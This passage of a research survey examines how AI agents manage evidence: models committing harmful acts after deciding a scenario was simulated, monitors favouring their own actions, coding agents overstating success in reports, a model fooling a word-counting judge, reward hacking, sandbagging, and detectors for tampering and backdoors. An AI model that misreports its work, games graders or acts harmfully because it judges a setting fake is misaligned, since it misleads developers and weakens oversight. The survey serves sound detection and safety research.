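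Anthropic built 12 simulated scenarios to provoke biased reasoning and had another model grade the results from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). It also created new capture-the-flag exercises that a model could solve only by going out of bounds, and counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated exercises and counted attempts to deliver harmful code to an outsider.

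| Model | Average biased-reasoning score | Severely harmful act, Anthropic's exercises | Attempted delivery, UK exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 4.6 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | about 4 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 1.7 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | about 1.6 | 33% | 0.3% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 improved on Mythos 5 in every column. But Mythos 5 acted harmfully far more often than Opus 4.8 despite scoring slightly better on biased reasoning, and most of Anthropic's older models scored worse than both on that measure. Bias alone doesn't explain why Mythos 5 was so much more dangerous. It may have been more reckless, or better able to carry out a harmful plan. When Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 didn't complete an attack in the UK exercises, they mostly cited practical obstacles, while the newer models mostly said that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

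The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in only 2 percent of the UK runs. The newer Anthropic models considered it much more often, and suspecting such a test may make a model behave better. In Anthropic's exercises, the models committed severe harm only when they believed at least part of the situation was fake, and this time they were right. In about a quarter of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors.

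Anthropic searched its training records for a cause and found no single one. Mild biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2 to 4 percent of training episodes. The most common form was reasoning that the tests wouldn't check for a violation. The rate didn't rise during training, which suggests the rewards weren't encouraging such reasoning. However, the search looked for cases where a model recognized a rule and then found a reason not to follow it, so it could miss cases where a model misread its situation without mentioning a rule.

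In about 0.025 percent of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that the setting was simulated. Most of these episodes were computer tasks with a flaw that made the intended solution unavailable. The model was right that the settings were simulated, so training may have taught it to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest a broader cause, that training favors models whose conclusions help them finish their tasks, whether or not the evidence supports those conclusions. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect.

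There is better evidence for a remedy. Some of Anthropic's training tasks contain a legitimate obstacle and reward the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic left these tasks out of the released version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and staff found that version more usable. It later took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it with a broader set of such tasks. The copy's average bias score fell from 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left the tasks out.

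### Models with political personas

Assigning a model a persona can also make it read evidence selectively. *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (Dash, Reymond and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with eight political and demographic personas. With a persona, the models were up to 9 percent worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Models with political personas were up to 90 percent more likely to evaluate evidence on gun control correctly when the right answer suited their assigned politics. Prompts meant to remove the bias mostly failed.

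Without such personas, models may not show the human pattern. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning on what they call base models, whose behavior didn't match what the researchers expected from people. A model playing a partisan may misread a table because a partisan would. Reading the table correctly wouldn't interrupt any plan of the model's, whereas Mythos 5 would have had to give up the route it was pursuing.

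## How AI agents judge and report their own work

Claude Mythos 5 misread its surroundings while it still had a plan to carry out. An agent can also misjudge its work after finishing it, when it has to decide whether the work succeeded and tell someone. Developers depend on these judgments because coding agents often review their own changes before anyone accepts them, and an agent's closing report may be all that a developer reads.

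### The same code in two places

Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action more favorably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. To measure it, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write repairs for real programs and then rate how correct the repairs were. The models gave their ratings in three settings:

- In a fresh context, the repair appears in a user's message at the start of a new conversation.
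- In the previous-turn setting, it appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn setting, the model writes the repair and rates it in a single reply.

The repair is the same each time, so neither differences in the code nor a model's bias toward its own style can explain differences in the ratings.

The programs came with tests that show which repairs work, so Khullar and colleagues could calculate AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working repair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one (a tie counts as half). Perfect ratings score 1 and guesses score 0.5. In one comparison, AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn setting and 0.89 in the same-turn setting. It fell mostly because ratings rose more for failing code than for working code.

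All ten models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, showed the bias on at least some tasks. In one task, the researchers planted comments in a program to encourage insecure code, and kept the cases where a model followed them. In one setting, the monitor (a model that checks actions for errors or danger) was five times as likely to approve the insecure change when the conversation presented it as the monitor's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak was its own previous action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving a model more room to reason didn't consistently help.

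### Why a label has little effect

Models' tendency to favor their own work does not seem to come mainly from believing they wrote it. When Khullar and colleagues showed models the code in a fresh context and changed only a sentence about who had written it, average ratings typically moved by less than half a point out of ten. Xiao and Yu similarly found that describing unproductive work as an agent's own had no detectable effect on whether the agent changed direction.

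Position in the conversation also explains only part of the bias. In the coding tasks, the bias was strongest when a model's own text appeared in its own turn, and it mostly disappeared when the researchers put another model's code there instead. In the computer-use tasks, however, the models were more lenient even toward actions that the researchers had written for them.

One possible reason is that language models learn to continue a text coherently, and someone who has just offered a solution rarely calls it broken. Khullar and colleagues suggest that producing something acts as a commitment, but they leave the mechanism to later research. A label in a user's message creates no such commitment, and a model may have reason to doubt the label.

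The bias is easy to miss because developers usually test monitors on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models. In the coding comparison, AUROC on another model's repairs was 0.99 in all three settings. Suppose a developer finds that 95 of 100 failing examples in her test set are rated below 6, and she sets the system to block everything below 6. In use, the monitor rates repairs it has just written, and it rates failing code two points higher. If 30 of 100 failing repairs would have been rated 4 or 5 in a fresh context, they now get a 6 or 7 and go through. The system then blocks 65 failing repairs instead of 95, which her test could not have shown because it included none of the monitor's own repairs.

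Copying the action into a new conversation before asking for a rating avoids most of the bias. The experiments used short tasks and models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how large the bias is in current agents that work for hours.

### What coding agents claim to have done

A developer who doesn't ask an agent to rate its work will usually still read its report. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied such reports in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They call a claim unfaithful if the agent's own records contradict it or don't support it.

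To find out what kinds of unfaithful claims agents make, they collected cases in which a developer had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the problem. They compared each claim with the commands, outputs and files on record, and classified 339 of them. Some belong to more than one kind:

| Kind of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the changes to the wrong repository |
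| Misreported observation | 45 (13.3%) | An agent reported "All clean" when the output it had kept showed only that a check had run |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 (12.4%) | An agent presented one possible cause of silent audio as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent called a new version "deployed and healthy" on the basis of a health check of the old one |

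In all four examples, the agent had done some real work and then claimed more than the work had shown. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start without hanging. The plugin hung the next time the user tried it.

Developers are likely to notice when a feature that an agent reported as working doesn't work, and much less likely to complain that an agent understated its success. The table could therefore show a large share of overstated success even if agents overstated and understated their success equally often.

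To estimate how common unfaithful claims are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 435 reports. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.2 percent), and three or more in 57. The true share may be higher, because they didn't count a claim as unfaithful just because the agent hadn't tested it, and they left unresolved any claim they couldn't settle from the records. The developers in SWE-chat had all chosen to publish their logs, so the share may be higher or lower for other developers' agents.

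The researchers also built a detector from GPT-6 Astra and a checklist based on the four kinds of claim. It caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of its alarms were correct. Without the checklist, the same model caught 60 percent, and 79 percent of its alarms were correct. Judging by these figures, about one in five of the 2,356 claims in the comparison was unfaithful. Some of the detector's false alarms came from being too strict. For example, it flagged a claim that an installation had created a certain file because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterward, although such installations normally create it. Yang and colleagues warn that the human labels may share some of the detector's errors, which would make the detector seem more accurate than it is.

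An unfaithful report is evidence management only if its effect on the reader explains why the agent wrote it. Training could produce such reports if the program that scores an agent rewards confident endings. Yang and colleagues cite a model that predicts tool output and learned to add assurances of success. The assurances raised its scores from an AI judge without making its predictions more accurate. Nobody has shown that the agents in SWE-chat learned to overstate their work this way, and many of their errors look like carelessness about what a check covers.

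### Reports of success and reports of failure

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on the direction of the errors, because it checked agents' reports without waiting for a user to complain. The researchers had coding agents build or improve other agents. In two of the three groups of tasks, they compared each agent's final report with its logs, files and feedback. They faulted a report only if those records contradicted it, so an agent that honestly described its own tests wasn't faulted if its product later failed on hidden cases.

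Six of 42 reports on building an agent from nothing conflicted with the records, as did 3 of 19 on improving an existing one. All nine were among the 40 claims of completion. The other 21 reports were admissions of partial completion or failure. If the nine conflicts had been distributed at random among the 61 reports, the chance of all nine falling among the claims of completion would have been less than 2 percent.

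This pattern could still have an innocent cause. A claim that everything works is easier to disprove from the records than an admission that something doesn't, and an agent that admits a failure has probably checked its work more carefully. In four of the six false reports on new agents, the builder vouched for code that it had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, described what its finished program produced on two test cases, but the finished file differed from every version it had run.

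Carelessness is a less convincing explanation when the agent had just seen the bad results. Qwen3.6 announced that all the citations in its research tool worked, one round after receiving feedback that none matched. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's report left out four declines in performance that the agent itself had recorded. But the report also described two tasks as stuck at zero when one had scored 36 and then 22. That mistake hid another decline, but it also made the agent's work look worse than it was.

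The agents these builders produced also made false claims. In the third group of tasks, adding features to existing agents, 13 of the 33 delivered agents reported outcomes that their own logs or files contradicted. One reported that a change had been applied exactly once, when the log showed that it had never happened.

### Passing a test without doing the job

An agent can report its test results accurately and still be wrong about what they mean. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes how this happened in a repair to Django, a common toolkit for building websites. One of Django's output tools had a "flush" command that should have sent any waiting text on immediately but did nothing. The test writes text, calls flush, writes more text, and then checks whether a flush has happened at any point.

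A small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, left the flush command broken and made every write trigger a flush instead. The test passed, and the model reported that the problem was fixed. Gao traced the test and found that all the flushes came from the writes. The repair also caused a crash with some outputs that had worked before. Another small model, Devstral Small 2, repaired the command itself and also passed the test.

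Qwen didn't edit the test, and nothing suggests that it was looking for a way around it. Its report was wrong because it relied on a test that couldn't distinguish the two repairs. In another task, a Devstral run claimed a fix although its own edit had prevented both sets of tests from starting. Three Qwen runs also stopped the tests from starting on that task but didn't claim success, so a model without test results won't necessarily make a false report.

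Gao also gave two small models records of test runs and asked what the records showed. Of the 128 responses, 122 gave a verdict, and every verdict was correct. But only 95 of those 122 also got the facts right and claimed no more than the test covered. Scoring only the verdicts would have missed the problems in the other 27, of which 16 misreported facts and 11 overstated what the test had established.

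### GPT-4o's opinion of Vladimir Putin

In these ratings and reports, AI agents resemble people who interpret their own acts in a flattering way. Self-signaling also requires choosing the act partly for what it would reveal about oneself. An experiment on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, shows how easily one can confuse the two.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, adapted the essay experiment that psychologists use to study cognitive dissonance. GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or about an unrelated topic in statistics. The researchers then asked it to rate Putin as a leader, telling it to ignore the essay and give its true view. Its ratings still moved strongly toward the position it had argued.

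In a second study with 900 runs, Lehr and colleagues ordered the model to write a particular essay in half of the runs. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful. The gap between the ratings after favorable and unfavorable essays was 3.2 standard deviations when the model was ordered and 4.2 when it appeared to have a choice. Essay quality didn't explain the larger gap. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o has a functional analog of a human sense of self.

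In the large study by David Vaidis and colleagues, emphasizing people's freedom to refuse made no significant difference. GPT-4o thus fit dissonance theory's predictions about people more closely than the people in that study did. It may have learned the expected pattern from the many published descriptions of such experiments.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study and varied who wrote the essay. The model's ratings moved toward the essay's position even when the user had supplied the essay. However, they didn't repeat the comparison between letting the model choose which essay to write and telling it which to write. They argue that small changes in wording often have large effects on a model's output. This could explain why the first study found a difference between those two conditions,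 but they haven't shown that it does. In their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answer that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and that new data invalidate the criticism.

Cummins and colleagues' result is compatible with self-attribution bias. The arguments in a one-sided essay can sway a reader no matter who wrote it, but a repair to a program doesn't include an argument that the repair is good.

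### Why consistency isn't self-signaling

*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) builds three theories of attitude change (dissonance, self-consistency and self-perception) into simulated people as separate decision rules, then puts these simulated people through classic experiments. In the essay experiment, all three theories explain how an attitude changes after an act, and none requires that the person chose the act for what it would reveal.

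The researchers steered GPT-4o toward one essay in both conditions, and neither prompt presented the essay as a sign of anything about the model, so GPT-4o had no reason to choose on that basis.

The same applies to a coding agent that writes a repair because a user asked for one and then rates it too highly. One could treat the rating as the self-signaling act, as Mijović-Prelec and Prelec treat a statement. But they also used bonuses to vary how attractive the good news was, whereas Khullar and colleagues didn't vary how much a model stood to gain from believing that its code worked. Khullar and colleagues also found that telling a model the work was its own made little difference. This counts somewhat against self-signaling, because a favorable rating is good news about the model only if the work is its own.

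### Models' answers to Newcomb-like questions

Questions about Newcomb's problem address more directly whether an agent should choose an act because it is evidence of a good outcome. In early 2026, *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* reported an informal test of seven leading models on some of these questions. All seven said they would take only the opaque box, as evidential decision theory recommends.

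Their other answers fit that theory less well. In one variant, the prize in the opaque box was $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. With a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, the news value is then about $991 for taking one box and $1,010 for taking both. The evidential rule now favors taking both boxes unless the predictor is more than 99.95 percent accurate, but only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both. Grok calculated both values correctly and still took one box.

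The author also asked the models whether they would smoke in a world where a gene causes both smoking and cancer, a case with the same structure as that of the woman who likes tea. The six models that answered all chose to smoke, although Kimi wasn't very confident. Their choice is evidence against a simple preference for good news and fits functional decision theory better. The models may also be repeating the most common answers in their training data. The author asked each question only a few times and found that the models' stated confidence changed with the wording.

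DTBench, a benchmark from Redwood Research, has a larger set of questions. According to Epoch AI, 407 of them test whether a model can reason correctly about such problems, and another 130 are about attitudes and have no correct answer. The attitude questions can be hard to interpret. *opus 4 7 part 1 the model card* gives an example in which an AI assistant notices that a program will produce an agent that follows causal decision theory. The question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" every time, which counts as a causal answer, but someone who rejects causal decision theory could also think no warning is necessary.

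A model's choice in a game can also be evidence about another player. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes a game where a model decides whether to give up one point so that its copy gains two. Evidential reasoning, unlike causal reasoning, favors giving up the point, as with the two programs that could send each other a million dollars. As the title indicates, reinforcement learning in this game moved Kimi toward causal reasoning, so further training can change a model's attitude on such questions.

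*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can induce models to cooperate. This is closer to a test of self-signaling, because greater similarity makes a model's choice better evidence about the other player. But a model might cooperate with a similar player out of something like loyalty, or because it reasons that both are running the same procedure. The choice in these games is also evidence about what another player will do, whereas in the self-signaling that Prelec and Bodner describe, it is evidence about one of the agent's own traits.

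### A result that would show self-signaling

A convincing experiment would keep an act's effects the same and change only what the act indicates about the agent, as the cold-water experiment did. Suppose a coding agent can reread a file before finishing, which takes a little extra effort and has no effect on its work. In half of the runs, the agent reads a document stating that copies of the model without a certain hidden flaw tend to reread more. In the other half, the document states that those copies tend to reread less. If the agent signals to itself, it should reread more in the first group than in the second.

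A shift like this wouldn't be enough to show that a model was signaling to itself, because the model might take the document as a hint about how it ought to behave, or try to impress whoever reads the log. The researchers could tell some copies that a reliable test has already shown whether they have the flaw. Rereading would then give those copies no new evidence about the flaw, so a model that was signaling to itself should stop adjusting its rereading, while one that was following a hint should continue. Hiding the model's rereading from any assessor would help rule out an attempt to impress.

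Højmark and colleagues used a similar method, training copies of o3 on invented documents about what a grader rewards. The copies changed their behavior, but the documents described what an act would earn rather than what it would reveal about the model. No one seems to have published a version in which the act reveals something about the model but earns no reward, so self-signaling has not yet been shown in a language model.

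## How to detect evidence management

Investigators can look for other kinds of evidence management much as they do for self-signaling. They change something that matters only to an agent that cares how the evidence looks, and see whether the agent's behavior changes. If they can't run the agent again, as with most people and organizations, they can compare its records with another source. Six tests are useful, but innocent behavior can produce a positive result on any of them.

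### Reverse which result is welcome

Suppose a coding agent checks every change it makes to a program. Its logs show that it repeats 60 percent of failed checks and 5 percent of passed ones. This looks like selective stopping, but the failures may be surprising, and it is reasonable to repeat a check that gives a surprising result.

To find out how much asymmetry is reasonable, suppose the check is right 90 percent of the time, repeated checks err independently, and releasing a faulty change is as bad as rejecting a sound one. If 90 percent of changes are sound, then 18 percent of changes fail the first check, and half of those failures are false alarms. After a failure, the agent should consider the change equally likely to be sound or faulty, and a second check would make it 90 percent sure one way or the other. After a pass, it should be 98.8 percent sure that the change is sound. A failure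 on the second check would lower that only to 90 percent, so the agent would release the change anyway.

| Share of changes that are sound | Chance a change is sound after a pass | Chance a change is sound after a failure | What an unbiased agent does if checks are cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.8% | 50% | Repeats every failure and no passes |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | Has no more reason to repeat one than the other |
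| 10% | 50% | 1.2% | Repeats every pass and no failures |

If 90 percent of its changes are sound, the agent in the example repeats too few failures. If half are sound, the value of information explains none of the gap between the 60 percent of failures and the 5 percent of passes that it repeats, and the gap does harm. An agent that reports only its latest result will then report a pass for about 15 percent of faulty changes, compared with 10 percent if it checked each change once.

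Habit is another innocent explanation for rerunning failed tests, since programmers often do so in case the fault was temporary. To rule this out, an investigator can ask the agent to reproduce reported bugs, so that a failed test means the agent has succeeded. If half of the reports are genuine, passes and failures are again equally informative. An agent acting out of habit will still rerun failures, while one that stops testing once it gets good news will now rerun passes.

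Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich developed a version of this test for agents that analyze data in *Inference After Coding Agents* (2026). It uses the p-value, the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less. In one experiment, GPT-6 Luna was given survey data on immigration and support for welfare and asked to lead with the most compelling finding. It tried six outcomes and reported the one with the clearest negative estimate, which had a p-value of 0.012.

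Gunsilius and colleagues then restarted the agent on 1,000 smaller samples of the data. In 500 of them, the analysis it had first chosen gave a p-value at least as low as the original, and in the other 500 a higher one. Luna chose the same analysis 79 times in the first group and 32 times in the second. From these counts, they estimated that a favorable result made the agent 2.4 times as likely as usual to choose the analysis. Multiplying the p-value by that factor raises it to 0.030, which is weaker evidence but still significant.

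The distortion can be much larger. On simulated data with no real effects, an analysis fixed in advance should give a significant result about 5 percent of the time. When asked for a compelling finding, Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54 percent of the time and Luna 98 percent. The correction reduced Luna's rate to 5.1 percent, but it also made real effects harder to find. The corrected analysis detected one modest effect in 49.5 percent of datasets, compared with 78.8 percent for an analysis fixed in advance. These results don't prove that the agents meant to mislead anyone, because being asked for a compelling finding encourages them to report selectively.

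The test can also fail because the investigator is wrong about which result the agent favors. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents personas that favored or opposed immigration. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 agents with anti-immigration personas found significant negative effects of immigration on support for welfare, and 9 of 19 with pro-immigration personas found significant positive effects. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, no agent reported a significant result that suited its persona. An investigator who reversed only the personas' views on immigration would have concluded that Luna was not managing its evidence, although it was selecting for significant results.

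The reruns must also look genuine. In early trials, agents noticed that the sample sizes in the data's documentation didn't match the data, and spent part of their analysis trying to reconcile the two.

### Ask a reader with nothing at stake

An investigator can test for biased reasoning by giving the same evidence to a reader who has no plan to protect. If the two reach different conclusions, the innocent explanation may be a difference in background. For example, Claude Mythos 5 had seen instructions in its session that the isolated copies had not.

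For a fairer comparison, the investigator can give a fresh copy of the agent the same instructions and the full record but a different job, such as reporting whether the systems are real instead of breaking into them. Besides a verdict, she should ask both readers how much each piece of evidence changes the odds, since they may have started with different beliefs. If every available reader has a stake in the answer, she can use two with opposite stakes and use the difference between their answers to estimate how much a stake matters.

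A copy of the same model may share the agent's mistakes, so agreement between them may hide a bias. The agent's record may also pass the bias on. If its summary has turned real people into "personas", a reader who starts from that summary no longer has the original evidence. The question can also affect the answer. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) warns that asking a model whether it is in a test may make it suspect one.

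### Compare with a measure the agent can't affect

In the pollution studies, satellites and engineers who visited unannounced provided measurements that factories and local governments couldn't easily influence. For an AI agent, the equivalent is a hidden test or a rerun on data it has never seen.

*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) explains in causal terms why this works. A false measurement changes only the reading, while a change in the thing itself can also affect whatever depends on it. Suppose the timer on a shop's website shows pages loading twice as fast as before. If the pages really are faster, fewer customers should give up before paying, but if someone has altered the timer, only the reported time will change.

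*BAITBENCH* (2026) applies the test to agents that have an optional shortcut in a machine-learning task. Two AI judges receive each agent's recomputed scores on the public test data and on held-out data, along with a record of what the agent read, wrote and ran. The judges classed 79 percent of a Claude Opus agent's runs as reward hacking, which means raising the score illegitimately. Adding a validity rule to the instructions lowered this rate to 73 percent. It lowered GPT-5.4's rate from 62 to 38 percent, while a Kimi model's rate stayed at about 21 percent. Because the researchers planted the shortcuts, these rates don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

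A gap between the two scores can be innocent. If an agent honestly tries 50 designs and submits the one with the best public score, that design will usually score lower on new data, because part of its public score was luck. A program can also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones because of a bug that the visible tests don't cover, a problem that *EvilGenie* acknowledges in its own test suites. Investigators should therefore measure the gap in work they know to be honest and look for larger gaps. They should also examine imperfect scores, because some agents in *EvilGenie* cheated and still failed a visible test.

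The test misses exploits that work on both measures. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reran agents' submissions on held-out data and found that some exploits still worked. For example, a program that games a badly chosen scoring rule will game it on new data too.

### Look for bunched and missing results

An investigator who has only the managed records can still compare them with the pattern she would expect if nobody had interfered. Suppose an ambulance service records about 100 arrivals in every half minute between six and nine minutes, except for 160 in the half minute before the eight-minute target and 40 in the half minute after it. About 60 arrivals seem to have been moved from just after the target to just before it. For missing results, she can check whether gaps are more common when bad results are forecast than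 on random dates, as researchers did with air-quality monitors.

The 60 arrivals may be genuine, because crews who know the target may drive faster when they are about to miss it. Rounding can also produce clusters, and equipment may fail more often in the conditions that produce bad readings. An independent clock would distinguish fast driving from altered records. Rounding and equipment faults should also occur in places or periods that have no target, so a comparison with those would help identify them.

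This test needs many records, and it can't identify which of the 160 arrival times someone altered. Staff can also easily defeat it by changing a time of 8:20 to a random time between five and eight minutes. There will then be no spike before the target, though there will still be a shortage after it.

### Fix the rules in advance and record every attempt

In the drug laboratory example, a reader who saw every run could tell how much evidence a pass provided. To make the same judgment possible for an agent's results, an investigator can have the agent state, before it sees any results, what it will measure, what will count as success and when it will stop. Software that the agent can't edit then logs every attempt.

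Without a record of every attempt, a few extra attempts can make a success nearly meaningless. If an agent runs 20 independent analyses of data with no real effects, and each has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, it has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one significant result. If it reports only that result, readers will assume the chance of a false positive was 5 percent.

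An agent may depart from its plan for innocent reasons, such as a broken machine or a mistake in the plan. The investigator can ask whether the agent would have noticed the same mistake if it had liked the result, and can require the agent to report the planned analysis alongside the revised one.

The rules must also be specific enough that an investigator can tell when they are broken. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told two coding agents to choose, among defensible analyses, the one that best fit a hypothesis. One agent planned less explicitly but did not relax any criterion it had stated. The other more often used a rule that counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two measures was significant, doing so in 5 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 under ordinary instructions. An investigator who checked only whether the agents had followed their plans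 would have missed both changes.

An agent can also test its plan privately before registering it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that ordinary preregistration can't protect analyses that use language models. A researcher could run an existing model on the data a hundred times and then register the version that worked. The paper's remedy is to preregister the analysis for the next model, which she can't test in advance because it doesn't exist yet.

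Investigators also need rules for themselves. Gunsilius and colleagues warn that rerunning an agent until the corrected p-value becomes significant is selective stopping, which can invalidate the correction.

### Ask for a report in which admission costs nothing

An agent often knows things about its work that no log shows, but it has little reason to reveal them if admitting them lowers its score. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that penalty. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a user, OpenAI then asked it to confess by listing the instructions its answer should have followed, judging whether it had followed each one, and mentioning any uncertainties. In training, a separate program scored the confession only for honesty, and the confession did not affect the answer's score.

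In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all answers, including those that followed the instructions. If half of the answers broke an instruction, the model would have failed to confess about 9 percent of its violations, and if a tenth did, 44 percent.

In one experiment, a model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge scoring it was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the judge by putting "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but those became more honest during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

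*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by comparing how hard it is to succeed honestly or by deception. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming problem and a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader. Cheating then earns more reward than honest work. In its confession, the model could falsely deny cheating, which may again fool the judge half the time. But an honest admission should convince the judge more often, and so earn more reward, because the model can easily show how it cheated.

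This argument works best for misbehavior that the model knows about and the judge can verify. When confessions failed, the model had usually misunderstood an ambiguous instruction or hadn't noticed its mistake. A model that has convinced itself that real systems are simulated may similarly have nothing to confess. Barak and colleagues also note that a model may honestly answer the questions it is asked but leave out problems nobody asked about.

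Admitting an act is also easier than admitting the reason for it. Training improved confessions in most of the follow-up tests, but they seemed to get worse in a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. Under the test's instructions, a model scoring above 50 percent would not be deployed. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not clearly say that it did so to stay below the limit.

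An admission may be false, because an agreeable model may confess to whatever the question suggests. Investigators can check for this by asking the same question in sessions where nothing went wrong. In the follow-up tests, the model usually claimed good behavior in such sessions or didn't mention the issue, even before confession training.

Other methods change when the model reports or which weights produce the report. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained agents to call a reporting tool while they are secretly misbehaving. For GPT-4.1, this reduced the rate of successful attacks that escaped detection from 56 to 6 percent. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a small set of additional weights that stay switched off while the model does its main work, so training the reporter can't change how the model behaves in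 that work. OpenAI's method can't guarantee this because it trains the same weights for both jobs.

### Detectors that examine the model

Researchers have also tried to detect tampering from a model's internal activity. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), the early reference point for this work, introduced four sets of examples, each with several measurements of the same fact. In one set, a short program may remove a diamond from a vault, and three measurements check the diamond's shine, hardness and name. If the program swaps the diamond for a hard rock and rewrites the functions that report shine and name, all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

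A detector has to tell these fake successes from real ones without seeing any labeled examples of tampering. It gets simple cases where the measurements are known to be right and harder cases where they may not be. One method relies on failed tampering. If two measurements indicate that the diamond is present and the third indicates that it isn't, something has probably interfered with them. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity, to recognize such cases, then applied it to cases where all the measurements agreed.

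This method beat simple baselines on the diamond programs, on stories about an AI with a profit target, and on a set of text-editing puzzles. No method beat the baselines at telling correct programs from incorrect ones that passed their tests, the task closest to ordinary coding. Roger and colleagues think the puzzles and the coding task may have been unrealistic because neither contained failed attempts that left strong evidence of tampering. But an agent that tampers competently may not leave such evidence either.

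Later detectors look for any unusual process behind an answer. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained small models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one kind of name and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. They gave detectors trusted examples of correct answers, then tested whether the detectors could identify the faulty process on harder questions. The best detector's AUROC averaged 0.94 on one model but only 0.79 on another, and no detector worked on every task. Using more names, so that the detectors couldn't just recognize a familiar one, usually made detection harder.

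Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, made many small changes to a model's weights and recorded how each change affected its answers. If a suspect answer comes from the same process as a trusted one, the same changes should strengthen or weaken both. The method scored 0.98 or better at finding backdoors in language models. (A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone trains into a model and that a particular input triggers.)

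A backdoor differs from evidence management because researchers know exactly when the backdoor is active, whereas in ordinary work nobody can label the sessions in which an agent was protecting a belief. An unusual process can also be innocent, as when a model finds a new and correct way to solve a problem.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if the behavior is rare. Suppose 2 percent of sessions contain evidence management, and a detector catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. In 10,000 sessions, it would flag 160 of the 200 that contain the behavior and 490 of the other 9,800. Only about a quarter of its 650 alarms would be correct. If its scores for the two groups of sessions follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.96, so even a better detector than Johnston and colleagues' best would have this problem.

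How common the behavior is depends heavily on the work. Huang and colleagues gave 17 models 38 research tasks without asking them to cheat or forbidding it. The models reward-hacked in 30.5 percent of open-ended research tasks and 2.9 percent of narrower ones that required a specific program. Reward hacking isn't always evidence management, but the same detector would do very differently at these rates:

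| Share of sessions with the behavior | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 2% (the example) | 25% |
| 2.9% (narrow tasks) | 32% |
| 30.5% (open-ended tasks) | 88% |

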